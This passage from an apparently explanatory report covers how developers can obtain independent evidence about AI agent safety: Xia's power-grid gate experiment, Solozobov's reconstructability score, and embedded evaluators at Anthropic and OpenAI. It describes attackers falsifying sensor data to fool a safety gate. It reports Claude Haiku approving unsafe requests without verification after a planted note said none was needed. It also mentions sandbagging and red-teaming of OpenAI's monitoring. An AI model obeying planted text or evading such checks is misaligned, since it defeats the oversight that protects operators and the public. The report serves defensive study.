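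Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the value of independent evidence in a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power the installations export, and an agent can ask to raise the limits. A gate estimates the current voltages, predicts how much the request would raise them, and rejects the request if any voltage would exceed the safe maximum. The agent and the usual gate rely on the same data. In the main attack, an adversary falsifies the reports from the solar installations to make voltages appear lower than they are. The false readings differ so little from the true ones that standard tests for bad data seldom detect them.

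| How the gate checks a request | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the same data as the agent | 95% | 3% |
| Also asks the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Uses the same data with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Checks that customers' meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the risk from up to four customers' meters | 3% | 21% |

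Asking the compromised source again barely helped. Stricter limits on the same data blocked most unsafe requests but also every safe one. Xia had chosen safe requests within 1% of the voltage limit, so these rejection rates are higher than they would be in ordinary operation.

The result also depended on how the gate used the meter readings. When it only checked whether they agreed with the existing estimate, the attacker could hide a small error at the few places that mattered. Adding the predicted voltage rise directly to each meter's reading kept the false estimate of the present voltage from affecting the answer. Xia also tested a gate that combined the same readings with all the other data to produce a new estimate. With both gates set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the one using the new estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests under attack, compared with 8% for the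 one that added the rise directly to the readings.

For an AI update, this suggests that the developer should use the outside record to decide whether a violation occurred. If the database log shows a deletion, averaging in the agent's own account should not cancel that finding.

The first version of the full gate, which also tried part of each request and measured the response, calculated the expected rise partly from the installations' reported output. Attackers who knew the gate's design falsified those reports and got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then based the prediction on the operator's own limits, and a new attack got 20% through. Separate sources can also share a mistake. When the network's records placed a solar installation on the wrong electrical phase, the meters had the same error. In those cases, the full gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the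 usual gate.

Xia also put Claude models in the agent's role. Without an enforced gate, they usually read the meters before deciding. But when a note in the data claimed that no verification was necessary, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. In a later experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the full gate as a tool and did so in at least 93% of episodes. Requiring them to use it did not reduce violations, because the gate's mistakes caused almost all the remaining ones. The requirement prevented all 72 violations by a simple program that otherwise never called the gate, but only by blocking every request.

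Separate records need extra storage and may contain private data. They also help only when a violation has an effect outside the model, such as a deleted file, so they would not expose sandbagging.

### Check whether an outsider could reconstruct the result

Two safety tests can report the same score even though one kept every tool call and permission decision and the other kept only a pass mark. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring from 0 to 1 how well someone could reconstruct the decisions behind a result. The method covers eight properties:

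- what the agent did;
- what it had permission to do;
- what the monitor could see;
- which policy applied at the time;
- who was responsible;
- whether someone could replay the run under changed conditions;
- whether the evidence is enough for the claim;
- whether the agent may have known it was in a test.

The first version of the software uses a simpler score based on 12 fields. Solozobov applied it to four existing sets of records that looked alike. Their scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, equivalent to 5.5 and 10 of the 12 fields. None of the records contained enough information to replay the run under changed conditions. In an artificial example, a release check blocked a version that scored 0.542 and passed one with better logging that scored 0.667.

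For an update, the developer can score the predecessor and the candidate in the same way and treat a lower score for the candidate as a loss of evidence. This goes further than a reporting standard such as STREAM because it covers the underlying records as well as the published account. An average score could hide the loss of one essential record, so the developer should also require particular fields, such as the monitor's input.

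The evidence for the metric is thin. Solozobov used records from only one real testing system, plus files in general formats, and ran no new models. The study did not test whether people could reconstruct more decisions from records with higher scores. A high score cannot show that the records are true. A more direct test is to give an outsider the stored outputs and the judge's instructions and see whether they get the same recall.

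### Let outsiders choose and rerun the tests

A developer can apply all these checks and still choose which runs to include. An outside evaluator can draw runs at random from a list that the safety team did not write, such as the computing cluster's job records. If the developer omitted 5% of the runs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one omitted run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The evaluator can also choose new cases after the developer has finalized the candidate, and run both versions on them.

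This requires more access than outsiders usually get. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any further request. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and to government if those bodies failed to act.

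METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how an evaluator can describe redactions. METR assessed internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It told readers that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore tell whether hidden material might change the findings.

Embedded evaluators take up staff time and may learn trade secrets, and few organisations are qualified to do the work. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks with company laptops, supervised access and a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor. The paper predicts that the benefits will substantially outweigh the drawbacks, but the two early assessments it relies on were small. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days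 at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### What the September 2026 commitments have produced

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included external auditors.

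Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it model access and free usage.

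By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic cannot block METR's publications and can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

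Six people can examine only a small part of what such a company does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A random sample would help METR use its limited time well, but only for questions it thinks to ask.

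Redactions can limit what outsiders learn, as a METR report in November showed. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work". He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He also said the METR project began before the embedded evaluator commitment and is separate from it.

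OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes and criticises the terms of these agreements.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
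| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how an evaluator can report missing evidence. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

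Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal chat and can speak to only some of its staff. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

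One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and, as METR reported on 22 October, found several new vulnerabilities. The most relevant plan for release decisions is a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.
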